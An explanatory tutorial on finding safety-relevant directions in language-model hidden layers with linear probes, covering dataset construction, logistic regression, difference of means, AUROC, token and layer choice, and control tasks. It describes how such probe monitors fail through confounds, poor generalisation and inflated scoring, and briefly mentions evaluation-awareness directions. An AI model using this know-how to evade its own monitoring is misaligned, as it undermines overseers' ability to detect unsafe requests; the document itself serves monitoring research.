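# Finding a safety-relevant direction in a hidden layer with linear probes and activation patching, and testing it on held-out concepts

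## What a direction in a hidden layer is, and three claims made about it

A language model takes in text and predicts what comes next. Between the input and the prediction, it computes long lists of numbers that users don't normally see. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from one of these lists, such as whether the text asks for help with fraud. To build one, researchers run the model on labelled examples, save the numbers, and look for a weighted sum of them that is high for unsafe examples and low for safe ones. The weights in that sum define a direction in the space of possible lists.

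Safety teams like probes partly because they need little computation. The model computes its internal numbers anyway, and a probe adds one multiplication per number in the list, compared with the billions that a large model does for every word. Probes can also detect things that the output doesn't reveal. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harassment report that quotes a toxic message and then continues "The platform...". The model may carry on with "removed", an innocent word, even though a probe can detect the toxicity of the quote in the hidden layers. That output is harmless, but safety teams hope the same method would also catch harmful ones, such as a bland, helpful-looking answer to a request that a probe identifies as fraudulent.

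### From text to activations

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector (a list of numbers) for each one. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer is a stack of layers. Each layer does two things at every token position: attention brings in information from earlier positions, and then a feed-forward network processes the position on its own. Neither step replaces the vector already there. Both add to it. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), slightly simplified, the update is

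$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector at one position after layer $\ell$. This running vector is the residual stream, a way of looking at transformers that owes much to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) and their *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. An activation is the vector that a layer produces for one token, which for most probes means the residual stream just after that layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into one number for each word in its vocabulary, and those numbers into probabilities for the next token.

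Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. A ten-token prompt therefore produces 320 activations, or about 1.3 million numbers. In such models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token's activations can depend on the whole prompt. This makes the last token an obvious place to fit a probe for a property of the whole request.

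### Directions, scores and projections

Suppose a layer produced three numbers per token instead of 4,096, and an unsafe request gave the activation $h = (2, 5, 1)$. The direction $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ is a unit vector, meaning its length is 1, since $0.36 + 0.64 = 1$. The activation's score on this direction is the dot product of $h$ and $v$, which is calculated by multiplying the numbers in matching places and adding the results.

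$$h \cdot v = 2(0.6) + 5(0) + 1(0.8) = 2$$

A harmless request with the activation $(1, 5, -2)$ scores $0.6 - 1.6 = -1$. The second number is the largest in both activations, but it doesn't affect either score because the direction has a zero in that position.

The projection of $h$ onto $v$ is the part of the activation that lies along $v$. It equals the score times the direction, here $(1.2, 0, 1.6)$. Subtracting it from $h$ leaves $(0.8, 5, -0.6)$, whose score is $0.48 - 0.48 = 0$. Removing a direction from a model means doing this subtraction at one or more layers while the model runs.

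A probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, where the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ come from training, and classifies the input as unsafe if the result is above zero. Dividing $w$ by its length gives a direction. A simpler method is to subtract the average safe activation from the average unsafe one, which gives the difference of means. The two results aren't interchangeable, though people often treat them that way, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why. If we double the first number in every activation and halve every later weight that multiplies it, the model's output stays the same. The first entry of the difference of means doubles, but the probe's first weight has to halve to give the same readout. The two vectors have the same number of entries and look alike in code, but the difference of means describes how unsafe activations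 are displaced from safe ones, while the probe's weights describe how to tell them apart, so a direction that is excellent for reading a concept may be a poor choice for changing it.

### The linear representation hypothesis

A weighted sum isn't guaranteed to find anything. The reason to expect that it will is the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature here is any property of the input, such as its language or its sentiment. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) popularised this version of the hypothesis in *Toy Models of Superposition* and noted that it isn't trivial. On their account, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by how strongly the feature is present. Their theoretical argument is that most of a network's computation consists of linear functions, which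 can pick up a feature easily if it is a direction. The classic illustration of adding and subtracting directions comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen".

The same work describes superposition, in which a network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. Each active feature then slightly changes the scores on neighbouring directions, so a slightly raised score on the "fraud" direction may come from a different feature.

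The evidence that would count against the hypothesis depends on how strongly it is stated. The claim that every feature is a single direction has already failed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) lists several counterexamples. The best known is the days of the week, which GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange in a circle, and a circle needs two dimensions. Yao and colleagues note that a two-dimensional plane is still linear in a broader sense, but it is not a single direction. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls an even stronger form, with universal and cleanly separated directions, "almost certainly false" for transformers. Nothing could refute the weak version, that some features are directions, because it allows for features that are not.

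Lee and colleagues' remedy is to make the claim about one thing at a time. Fix a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and say in advance how much error is tolerable. The feature is linearly represented there if some weights and offset satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\text{loss}(W h + b,\; y)\,\right] \le \varepsilon$$

where $y$ is the true label, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance. Now failure is possible: if even the best linear classifier misses the target, the hypothesis is false for that combination. A nonlinear classifier that succeeds on the same activations would make the verdict more convincing, since the information would then be present in some other shape.

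The result of a search for a direction can depend heavily on the choice of labels and dataset. One of the survey's cases is a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for "black stone or white stone" reached only 62–75% accuracy, while those for "my stone or your stone" reached 99%. The dataset can matter just as much. A set of word vectors called GloVe solved 75% of the analogies in earlier tests but under 30% in a larger one. So a failed search for an "unsafe" direction may mean only that the researchers' distinction between safe and unsafe differs from the one represented in the model, and a successful search establishes the direction only for the examples used.

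The proofs that training favours linear structure apply to the last layer, but Lee and colleagues observe that the clearest linear structure repeatedly appears in the middle layers in experiments. Nobody has a settled explanation for this, so the evidence for a safety probe in a middle layer has to come from experiments on that layer.

### How to score a probe

The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of examples that the probe labels correctly. It means little without a baseline. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) trained a probe to tell which words belong to names, such as those of people and places. The probe was right 93.5% of the time, but always guessing the most common label would have been right 86.1% of the time.

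AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) avoids the baseline problem and doesn't require a threshold. It is the probability that a random unsafe example scores above a random safe one. If three unsafe prompts score 9, 7 and 4, and four safe prompts score 6, 3, 2 and 1, there are twelve unsafe-safe pairs. The unsafe prompt scores higher in all but one of them (4 against 6), so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and a value well below 0.5 means the direction points the wrong way.

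A working alarm needs a threshold. Its false-positive rate is the share of safe inputs it flags, and its recall is the share of unsafe inputs it flags. With the threshold at 5, the alarm in the example flags one safe prompt in four and two unsafe prompts in three. Lowering the threshold raises recall but usually raises the false-positive rate too, so a fair comparison of two alarms uses recall at a fixed false-positive rate. For example, if both alarms are set to flag 1% of safe inputs, the better one is the one that flags more unsafe inputs.

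When unsafe requests are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate can produce far more false alarms than real detections. If 100 of a million requests are unsafe, a detector with 90% recall would catch 90 of them and raise about 10,000 false alarms. A high AUROC doesn't rule out poor recall at a low false-positive rate. If 5% of safe prompts score above every unsafe prompt and the other 95% score below every unsafe prompt, the AUROC is 0.95, but recall at a 1% false-positive rate is zero.

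### Readable, used, general

When someone announces an "unsafe direction" in a model, they may mean any of three things:

1. The concept is readable from the layer. The test is a probe's accuracy or AUROC on examples that it did not see in training.
2. The model uses what the probe reads. The test is an intervention, which removes the direction or swaps in its value from another input while the model runs, to see whether the behaviour changes.
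3. The direction is general. The test is its score on unsafe concepts that were absent from the training data, for instance hate speech after training on fraud.

These claims mostly arrived one at a time. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached linear classifiers, or probes, to every stage of image-recognition networks to test whether information about some factor was present there. They compared them to thermometers, because probes measure a network without influencing it. Probes also did well on a network before any training. Its random layers cut the error in recognising handwritten digits from 8% to 2%, so information can evidently be readable in a network that has not learned to use it. By 2020, the objection that a model may not use the information a probe can read had led to two kinds of experiment. In *Causal Mediation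 Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) called probing merely correlational and instead set parts of a model to the values they take on a different input. This was an early form of activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) wrote a practical guide, *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Elazar and colleagues used amnesic probing, which deletes the readable information and checks whether the model gets worse at its task. Their probes found phrase boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, but deleting that information left word-prediction accuracy unchanged at about 94%.

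Lee and colleagues make the same distinction between the formation of a representation and its use. Results from Palit and colleagues show how wide the gap between the two can look. In Gemma-2-2B, they switched off internal components that fed the toxicity probe but had no traced role in producing the next token. The average toxicity score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the next token never changed. They had selected the components for having no such role, which makes the unchanged tokens less surprising. When they switched off components that contributed to both the probe and the next token, 38% of the next tokens changed.

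A direction that works for one concept may not generalize to others. Vig and colleagues cite earlier work in which classifiers for detecting bias in learned representations picked up accidental patterns in their training data and failed on new data. Under Lee and colleagues' definition, a claim of linear representation covers one feature on one dataset, and a new unsafe concept changes both.

Which claims matter depends on the direction's purpose. A direction that serves only as an alarm has to be readable and general, but it could in principle work even if the model didn't use it. Removing a direction can change the model's behaviour only if the model uses that direction.

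In a hypothetical example, the evidence supports one of the claims but not the other two. A team collects 1,000 requests for help with fraud and pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, with similar wording and length. It trains a probe at layer 20 on most of the pairs, tests it on the rest, and gets an AUROC of 0.98. The pairing rules out the simplest explanations, such as prompt length, so it is fair to say that fraud is readable at that layer. Next the team removes the direction at layer 20 while the model answers the fraud requests. The model refused 92% of them before the removal and refuses 91% after it. Perhaps the refusals depend on another direction that carries the same information. The team then uses the probe to score a set of hate-speech prompts and their harmless counterparts, and the AUROC is 0.53. The highest-scoring texts all describe a person getting money by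 deceit, which fits fraud very well but fits hardly any hate speech. The team could not have learned from the 0.98 that it had only a good fraud detector.

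## Collecting prompts and training the probe

Building a probe starts with choosing the concepts and collecting unsafe prompts with matched safe ones, and it ends with scoring the fitted direction on prompts not used in the fitting. The fitting is quick, often taking well under a second. Most mistakes come from the prompts or from seemingly minor choices about tokens and layers.

### Collecting the prompts

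"Unsafe" is too vague to label consistently, so the first step is to split it into concepts, such as fraud, hate speech and weapons, and define each one precisely enough that two people would label the same prompts the same way. Each prompt needs a concept label as well as a safe or unsafe label, so that a whole concept can later be left out of training. It's best to drop doubtful cases at first. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. For their main datasets, they wrote only simple, uncontroversial statements whose truth the model was very likely to know, because otherwise a probe might have performed poorly only because the model didn't know the facts.

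The safe prompts matter as much as the unsafe ones. A probe can learn any difference between the two groups, so if the fraud requests are long and the harmless ones short, it can separate them by length alone. The two prompts in a matched pair are therefore as similar as possible apart from the concept. For example, "How can I get my grandmother to sign over her savings without realising?" could be paired with "How can I help my grandmother move her savings without paying a fee?" Marks and Tegmark used templates to get close matches. In one of their datasets, every statement names a city and a country, and is true only if the city is in that country. Adding the same statements with "not" in them to the training data made their probes more accurate on other datasets. This is probably because plausible-sounding statements tend to be true in the first set and false in the second, so plausibility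 no longer helps the probe separate true statements from false ones.

Writing pairs by hand is slow, so many teams use public datasets instead. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) combines 18 of them into a set of 105,000 prompts for detecting attacks on language models. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so any feature that identifies one of these eleven datasets also reveals the label of its prompts.

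A third option is to have a language model write the examples. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) did this for 500 concepts, with 144 training examples each. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive half by working the concept into its answers. The model under study wrote the negative half by answering instructions unrelated to the concept. A probe trained on these examples could therefore partly learn to tell the two models' writing apart. The test set also included harder negatives that use a related word in a different sense. The equivalent for a safety probe is a harmless prompt that looks harmful, such as "How do I kill a frozen process on my laptop?"

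Before fitting the direction, the team divides the prompts into three sets. They fit the direction on the training set, make choices such as the layer using the validation set, and compute the final score on the test set. Both prompts in a matched pair belong in the same set, as do near-duplicates. Otherwise the test set contains near-copies of training prompts.

### Saving the activations

The team keeps the model's weights frozen and attaches a forward hook to each layer. A forward hook is a small function that runs whenever the layer runs, and here it only copies the layer's output. For a model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token, one token's activations take up about 262 kilobytes at two bytes per number, so saving one token from each of 1,000 prompts takes about 262 megabytes. This is small enough that the team can save every layer and choose between them later.

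Two details can spoil the data without causing an error message. Programs usually run prompts in batches and pad the shorter ones with filler tokens, so "last token" has to mean the last real one. Chat models also expect a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's message begins and ends and where the reply should start. Some of these markers come after the request. Fomin uses "last token" to mean the end of the user's message, while *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) uses it to mean the end of the whole template. The activations at these positions differ, and a direction fitted at one may do worse at the other.

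### Fitting with logistic regression

The usual linear probe is a logistic regression. It turns the probe's output, $z = w \cdot h + b$, into a probability that the prompt is unsafe, $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Training searches for the weights $w$ and offset $b$ that minimise the loss

$$L(w,b) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\,y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\Big] + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert w\rVert^2$$

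where $n$ is the number of training prompts and $y_i$ is 1 for an unsafe prompt and 0 for a safe one. The first part punishes confident mistakes. If $z = 2$, then $p$ is 0.88, which costs 0.13 when the prompt really is unsafe and 2.13 when it is safe. The second part is the L2 penalty, which grows with the squared length of $w$. The constant $\alpha$ sets its strength.

Without the penalty, the weights would usually grow forever. Some weighted sum can almost always separate two hundred activations with 4,096 numbers each, even if the labels are random. Once the probe separates them, multiplying $w$ and $b$ by ten makes every probability more confident and every loss smaller. Because even random labels can be separated, perfect accuracy on the training prompts isn't evidence that the probe has found a meaningful direction.

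The penalty also changes which prompts determine the direction. At each training step, the loss pulls $w$ along

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i - p_i)\,h_i$$

so a prompt counts in proportion to its error. If the penalty is very strong, the weights stay close to zero and every probability stays close to the overall share of unsafe prompts. Every unsafe prompt then pulls equally hard one way and every safe prompt equally hard the other, which makes the result point along the difference of means. If the penalty is very weak and the data are separable, the easy prompts have almost no error left, and the hardest few determine everything. The direction then approaches the one with the widest possible gap between the two groups, known as the maximum-margin direction.

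### The difference of means and its correction

The difference of means, written $\Delta\mu$, needs no training loop, but it is weaker as a detector because it ignores how much the activations vary within each group. Some activation components that differ between safe and unsafe prompts may also vary widely with the topic, and $\Delta\mu$ does not reduce their weight to account for this.

The correction is a century-old piece of statistics called linear discriminant analysis. It multiplies the difference by the inverse of the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how much each number varies, and how the numbers vary together, among prompts with the same label:

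$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

Suppose a layer has only two numbers per token. Unsafe activations are higher than safe ones by 1 on average in both numbers, so $\Delta\mu = (1, 1)$. Within each group, we assume the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, with a variance of 4 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

Scoring with $(1,1)$ just adds the two numbers. The average unsafe score is then 2 higher than the average safe score, and the variance of the scores in each group is $4 + 0.25 = 4.25$. AUROC depends on the difference between a random unsafe score and a random safe one, which has a mean of 2 and a variance of $2 \times 4.25 = 8.5$, so

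$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{8.5}}\right) = \Phi(0.69) \approx 0.75$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$.

The corrected direction divides each entry by its variance, which gives $(1/4,\; 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)$. The gap between the averages becomes $0.25 + 4 = 4.25$. The variance is $0.25^2 \times 4 + 4^2 \times 0.25 = 4.25$, the same as before, so the AUROC is $\Phi(4.25/\sqrt{8.5}) = \Phi(1.46)$, or about 0.93. The cosine of the angle between the two directions is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, $4.25/(1.414 \times 4.008) = 0.75$, so they are about 41 degrees apart. Nearly all of the improvement comes from ignoring the noisy first number, since the second number alone would give an AUROC of 0.92.

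Logistic regression makes much the same adjustment. Marks and Tegmark prove that it finds the corrected direction when data is unlimited and both groups have the same covariance. They count this as a drawback if the aim is to find the direction along which the model represents truth. When another feature overlaps with that direction, logistic regression tilts away from the overlap to separate the groups more cleanly, so the direction it finds no longer matches the feature. In the two-number example, being unsafe adds $(1,1)$ to an activation, and only the difference of means recovers that direction. The two directions therefore need to be tested separately in a running model.

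With real activations, the covariance is the hard part. Two hundred prompts in two groups can vary in at most 198 independent directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the estimated variance is therefore exactly zero along the other 3,898, and the inverse doesn't exist. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, solve this by adding a constant $\lambda$ to every variance:

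$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. A huge $\lambda$ swamps the covariance and gives back the difference of means, and a small one applies almost the full correction. They measure $\lambda$ in units of $\tau$, the average variance per dimension. In the example above, $\tau$ is 2.125, and setting $\lambda = \tau$ gives an AUROC of 0.86, between the other two. There the extra constant only does harm, because the example assumes that the covariance is known exactly. When the estimate comes from a few hundred prompts, the constant protects against dividing by variances that look tiny by accident.

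The correction helps much more on some datasets than on others. Sadeghi and Becker tested directions for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. Near $\lambda = \tau$, the AUROC on unseen examples was 0.96–0.98 in all six combinations of model and concept, against 0.60–0.89 for the plain difference of means. Wu and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between a trained probe, which scored 0.940 averaged over four layers in two Gemma models, and the difference of means, which scored 0.942. Their concepts may have been easy to detect, since a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. True and false answers to the same question are much more alike, so variation between questions can more easily obscure the difference. Both methods take very little compute once the activations are saved, so it is worth trying both.

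### Which token to read

The last token is the natural default for reading a property of the whole request, but its activation also contains a lot of information about the token itself. For this reason, Marks and Tegmark read activations at the full stop after each statement. When they used the last word instead, the largest differences between activations sometimes reflected which word it was. For example, statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether or not they were true.

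The alternative is to pool the token scores into one score for the whole prompt. Suppose a 300-token prompt contains ten dangerous tokens that each score 6, while the rest score 0. The maximum is 6, but the mean is only 0.2 because averaging over the whole prompt dilutes short signals. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution but lets a single token determine the result. A harmless prompt of the same length with one odd token that scores 5 has a mean of 0.02, but its maximum is 5, almost as high as the dangerous prompt's. A compromise that appears in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) is to average the scores in a sliding window and take the highest average. With the 16-token window in *When Do Model Internals Help* (2026), the dangerous prompt would score 3.75 if its ten dangerous tokens were next to each other, and the harmless prompt would score 0.31.

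More elaborate rules learn which tokens to count. An attention probe trains a second vector that gives each token a weight, then classifies the weighted average. It has more parameters to train, and its result can depend on the random starting point. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training it from three random starts and averaging the scores. Mean pooling has a practical advantage over all of these rules because it scores each token separately, so the team can colour in the text and see which words trigger the probe.

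No rule for choosing or pooling tokens works best in every case. Sadeghi and Becker found that the last token worked better than max pooling for both concepts in all three models. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026), which used company-related topics, found that the last token worked best for environmental content and max pooling for social and governance content. Fomin's results depend on the token position even within one model. At layer 31 of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe tested on one dataset of harmful requests was right 65% of the time at the end of the template and 43% at the end of the user's message. On a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, it was right 29% of the time at the end of the template and 71% at the end of the user's message. A team that tried only one position could easily have concluded that one of these concepts wasn't readable.

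### Which layer to read

Published choices of layer range from less than halfway up the model to the final layer. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* used layer 31 of 80 in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Fomin used the final layer of an 8-billion-parameter one, although layer 27 was slightly more accurate (82.3% against 81.8% on datasets absent from training). Sadeghi and Becker chose their layer in advance, at 44% of each model's depth. When they later tried ten depths, their choice was within 0.004 AUROC of the best in every model.

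The exact layer often matters little, but not always. In three of the four model families that Llorente-Saguer tested, nearly every layer after the first few gave an AUROC above 0.92. In Qwen2.5, the same method scored below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20 and recovered only near the top. This dip may be unreliable, since another table in the same paper lists 0.968 for this kind of probe at layer 12. Either way, a team can't know beforehand whether the choice of layer will matter for its model, so it has to compare layers.

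The comparison between candidate probes must not use the test prompts. Suppose the activations contain no information about the concept, so every probe performs at chance. On 100 test prompts, each probe gets 50 right on average, with a standard deviation of about 5. If the team tries all 32 layers and the probes' errors are independent, the best one will get about 60 right. Reporting "60% at the best layer" would present noise as a weak finding, and the same probe would average 50% on fresh prompts. Probes at different layers actually make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the inflation, but the number of candidates grows quickly. Trying three pooling rules and four penalty strengths at each of 32 layers produces 384 probes.

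The remedy is to compare the candidates on the validation set, then run only the best one on the test set, once. Its validation score is still inflated, so the test score is reported as the result. Llorente-Saguer chose layers this way with 50 harmful and 50 benign prompts. *When Do Model Internals Help* chooses the length of training the same way, keeping the version of the probe that did best on validation data during 200 passes through the training set.

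### How strong a penalty, and how many examples

The same penalty on a probe's weights can affect two models very differently because their activations differ in scale. Sadeghi and Becker found an average variance per dimension of about 0.01 in their Llama model and 4,000 to 7,000 in their Gemma model. The standard deviation, or typical spread, is the square root of the variance, so it is roughly 0.1 for Llama and 60 to 80 for Gemma. A probe on the Gemma activations can get the same readout with weights hundreds of times smaller, so a penalty that would dominate the fit on Llama barely affects it. Fomin's setting, C = 1.0 in scikit-learn, is a common starting point (C is the inverse of the penalty's strength). To make such a setting comparable across models, the team can first standardise each dimension by subtracting its training average and dividing by its training standard deviation. The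 weights then apply to the standardised values, so the team has to divide each weight by that dimension's standard deviation to get a direction in the model's own activation space. This step is easy to forget before an ablation.

Teo, Nguyen and Abdullaev (2025), in *The Blessing and Curse of Dimensionality in Safety Alignment*, give a formula that ties the penalty to the amount of data. They consider linear classifiers whose weight vector is no longer than $L$, with $N$ examples in $D$ dimensions, and ask how well such classifiers can fit labels assigned by coin toss. For normally distributed activations, that ability is at most about

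$$L\sqrt{\frac{D}{N}}$$

up to a constant factor. The lower it is, the less room there is for fitting accidents. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves it, and so does halving the permitted length of $w$, which is what a stronger penalty achieves. The formula is no help in picking an exact value, because it is only an upper limit and leaves out the constant. In practice the team tries several strengths and keeps the one with the best validation score.

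In experiments, surprisingly few examples were enough to find a direction. Llorente-Saguer fitted directions with 10 to 100 prompts per class. The difference of means stopped improving at about 50, while a more flexible method was still improving at 100. *When Do Model Internals Help* allowed up to 20,000 training examples, but its task was to cover many kinds of unsafe response, not to find one direction for one concept.

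The test set often needs to be larger than the training set, especially for measuring recall at a 1% false-positive rate. With 100 safe test prompts, 1% is a single prompt, so one strange prompt can decide the result. Even with the 750 safe prompts in Llorente-Saguer's test set, the threshold depends on the seven or eight highest-scoring ones. For one of the models, recall was 0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.50 to 0.76.

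### A study with 100 examples per class

Llorente-Saguer's study combines most of these choices. It covers 12 small models (0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters) from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3 families. It uses a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and a version that other people had modified to remove its tendency to refuse from each family. The training set contained 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench collection and 100 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca collection. These aren't matched pairs, and AdvBench prompts all end in a full stop while Alpaca's rarely do, so the study stripped the final punctuation first. The test set had 670 harmful and 750 benign prompts, some of them from sources not used in training.

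The best method starts from the difference of means and then adjusts the direction to raise a smoothed version of AUROC on the training data. This objective covers all 10,000 pairs of one harmful and one benign prompt, and it increases when the direction gives the harmful prompt the higher score. Averaged over the 12 models, the adjusted direction reached an AUROC of 0.982 and a recall of 0.797 at a 1% false-positive rate, compared with 0.975 and 0.706 for the plain difference of means. (The paper's list of contributions attributes the 0.982 to the difference of means, but its results section attributes it to the adjusted direction.) Although the AUROCs differ by only 0.007, the adjusted direction catches about nine more of every hundred harmful requests at that false-positive rate.

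A random direction scored between 0.54 and 0.74 on the same test. These scores are above 0.5 partly because the study reversed the sign of any baseline that fell below it. Recall was a better check, since no random direction caught more than 8% of the harmful prompts. WildGuard, a specialised safety classifier with 7 billion parameters, reached an AUROC of 0.998 and a recall of 0.996. It needs a separate run of a large model for every prompt, while the probe adds about 4 milliseconds to a run that is already happening. All the prompts were single messages in plain English, and none were written to fool the probe.

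These headline results came from prompts without a chat template, because base models don't have one, and from an unusual form of max pooling. The study took the largest value of each activation dimension across all tokens, so the pooled vector may not match the activation at any single token. On the four instruction-tuned models, using the activation at the last token of the full chat template worked better, with an average AUROC of 0.993 and a recall of 0.908.

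Llorente-Saguer then compared the directions from the two pooling rules, using the same templated prompts and the same layer of each instruction-tuned model. They were 73 degrees apart on average. Two unrelated directions in a space with this many dimensions are typically close to 90 degrees apart, so these two were only slightly similar. Both were excellent detectors, even on activations pooled by the other rule, where the max-pooled direction had an average AUROC of 0.983 and the last-token direction had 0.940.

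Two directions can fit the training prompts equally well and still differ greatly. With 200 training prompts in 4,096 dimensions, at least 3,896 independent directions are at right angles to every training activation. Adding any of them to $w$ leaves all 200 training scores unchanged. If the added vector is as long as $w$ and at right angles to it, the new direction is 45 degrees from the old one. Because both give the same training scores, the choice between them depends on the fitting method and its penalty, and only new prompts can show whether that choice was good.

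The study also removed directions from the saved activations and fitted new probes to what was left. Removing the last-token direction changed the AUROC of the max-pooled probes by at most 0.02. Removing the last-token probes' own difference of means lowered their average AUROC from 0.993 to 0.780, so a second, weaker direction remained. With max pooling on raw prompts, the average after the equivalent removal was 0.598, and two of the four models fell almost to chance. The number of good directions therefore depends on how the team prepared the activations. These tests used only saved activations, so they don't show which of these directions, if any, the model uses.

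A direction can also become less effective after the model is trained further. In three of the families, the base model's difference-of-means direction still worked on the instruction-tuned version, with an AUROC at most 0.010 below that of the tuned version's own direction. In Gemma-3, however, the two directions were 73 degrees apart. At a 1% false-positive rate, the base model's direction caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts in the tuned model, while a newly fitted one caught 75.1%.

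## Checking what the probe has learned to read

A fraud probe with an AUROC of 0.98 on new prompts may detect fraud, or it may detect only a few telling words or a writing style that the unsafe prompts share. Researchers can narrow down the possibilities in several ways before changing anything in the running model. All of these checks use concepts from the training data, and most need only a few extra fits.

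### Training a probe on meaningless labels

A flexible probe can do well by memorising its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much this matters. They train a second probe of the same kind on a control task, which has random labels, and subtract its score from the score on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{score on the real task} - \text{score on the control task}$$

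The real task was to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might count as a verb in every sentence. A probe can do well on the control task only by recognising individual words and memorising their labels. A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. The two probes did about equally well on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score there by memorising words.

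This control works because the same words appear in the training and test sentences. Safety probes usually classify whole prompts, which rarely repeat. If a team gives every prompt its own random label, the training labels don't help predict the test labels, so the control AUROC averages 0.5 however flexible the probe is. Giving each group of prompts one random label is closer to the original control.

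Suppose a team writes its prompts from 40 templates, each used in both the training and test sets. For the control task, the team tosses a coin for each template and gives all its prompts the resulting label. A probe with a weak penalty gets 94% on the real labels and 90% on the control labels, a selectivity of 4 points. A second probe with a stronger penalty gets 92% and 61%, a selectivity of 31 points. The second probe is better evidence that fraud is readable, even though its accuracy on the real labels is slightly lower. A control score close to the real one is a concern because the probe may be recognising templates.

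A variant shuffles the real labels within each group. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses it for probes that predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position keeps each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were using information beyond position.

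*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity because the control task is unlike real language, where the same word, such as "love", can be a noun or a verb, and because the best model for the task is one that only memorises. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that scored 74.48% on its control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests pointed to the opposite. Selectivity is probably safest for comparing similar probes, such as two with different penalty strengths at the same layer.

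Random labels can also show whether a scoring procedure inflates a probe's results. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, re-examined published directions for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model represents a prompt as a test or as ordinary use. The published score is the largest distance between AUROC and 0.5, above or below, at any layer. Noël rebuilt the directions after randomly swapping the two sides of the training pairs, which makes the directions meaningless, and scored them the same way against the true labels. They reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 or 0.203, depending on how the prompts were formatted. Even a meaningless direction can score well because the procedure picks the best of dozens of layers and ignores the sign. Across 11 combinations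 of model and concept, some of them about refusal, only three real directions scored at least two standard deviations above the meaningless ones.

Even very high selectivity doesn't rule out a confound. A probe that reads only prompt length can do well on the real labels and badly on random ones, because randomizing the labels breaks their link with length as well as with fraud. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, overstates what selectivity shows when it treats a high value as a sign that the representation encodes the target property.

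### Comparing the probe with a word counter

The simplest test for a vocabulary confound is to train a classifier on the words alone. This classifier is a logistic regression on how often each word occurs in a prompt, with less weight given to words that occur in most prompts. It should use the same training and test prompts as the probe. If it does about as well as the probe, these test prompts provide no evidence that the probe reads anything beyond vocabulary, though it may.

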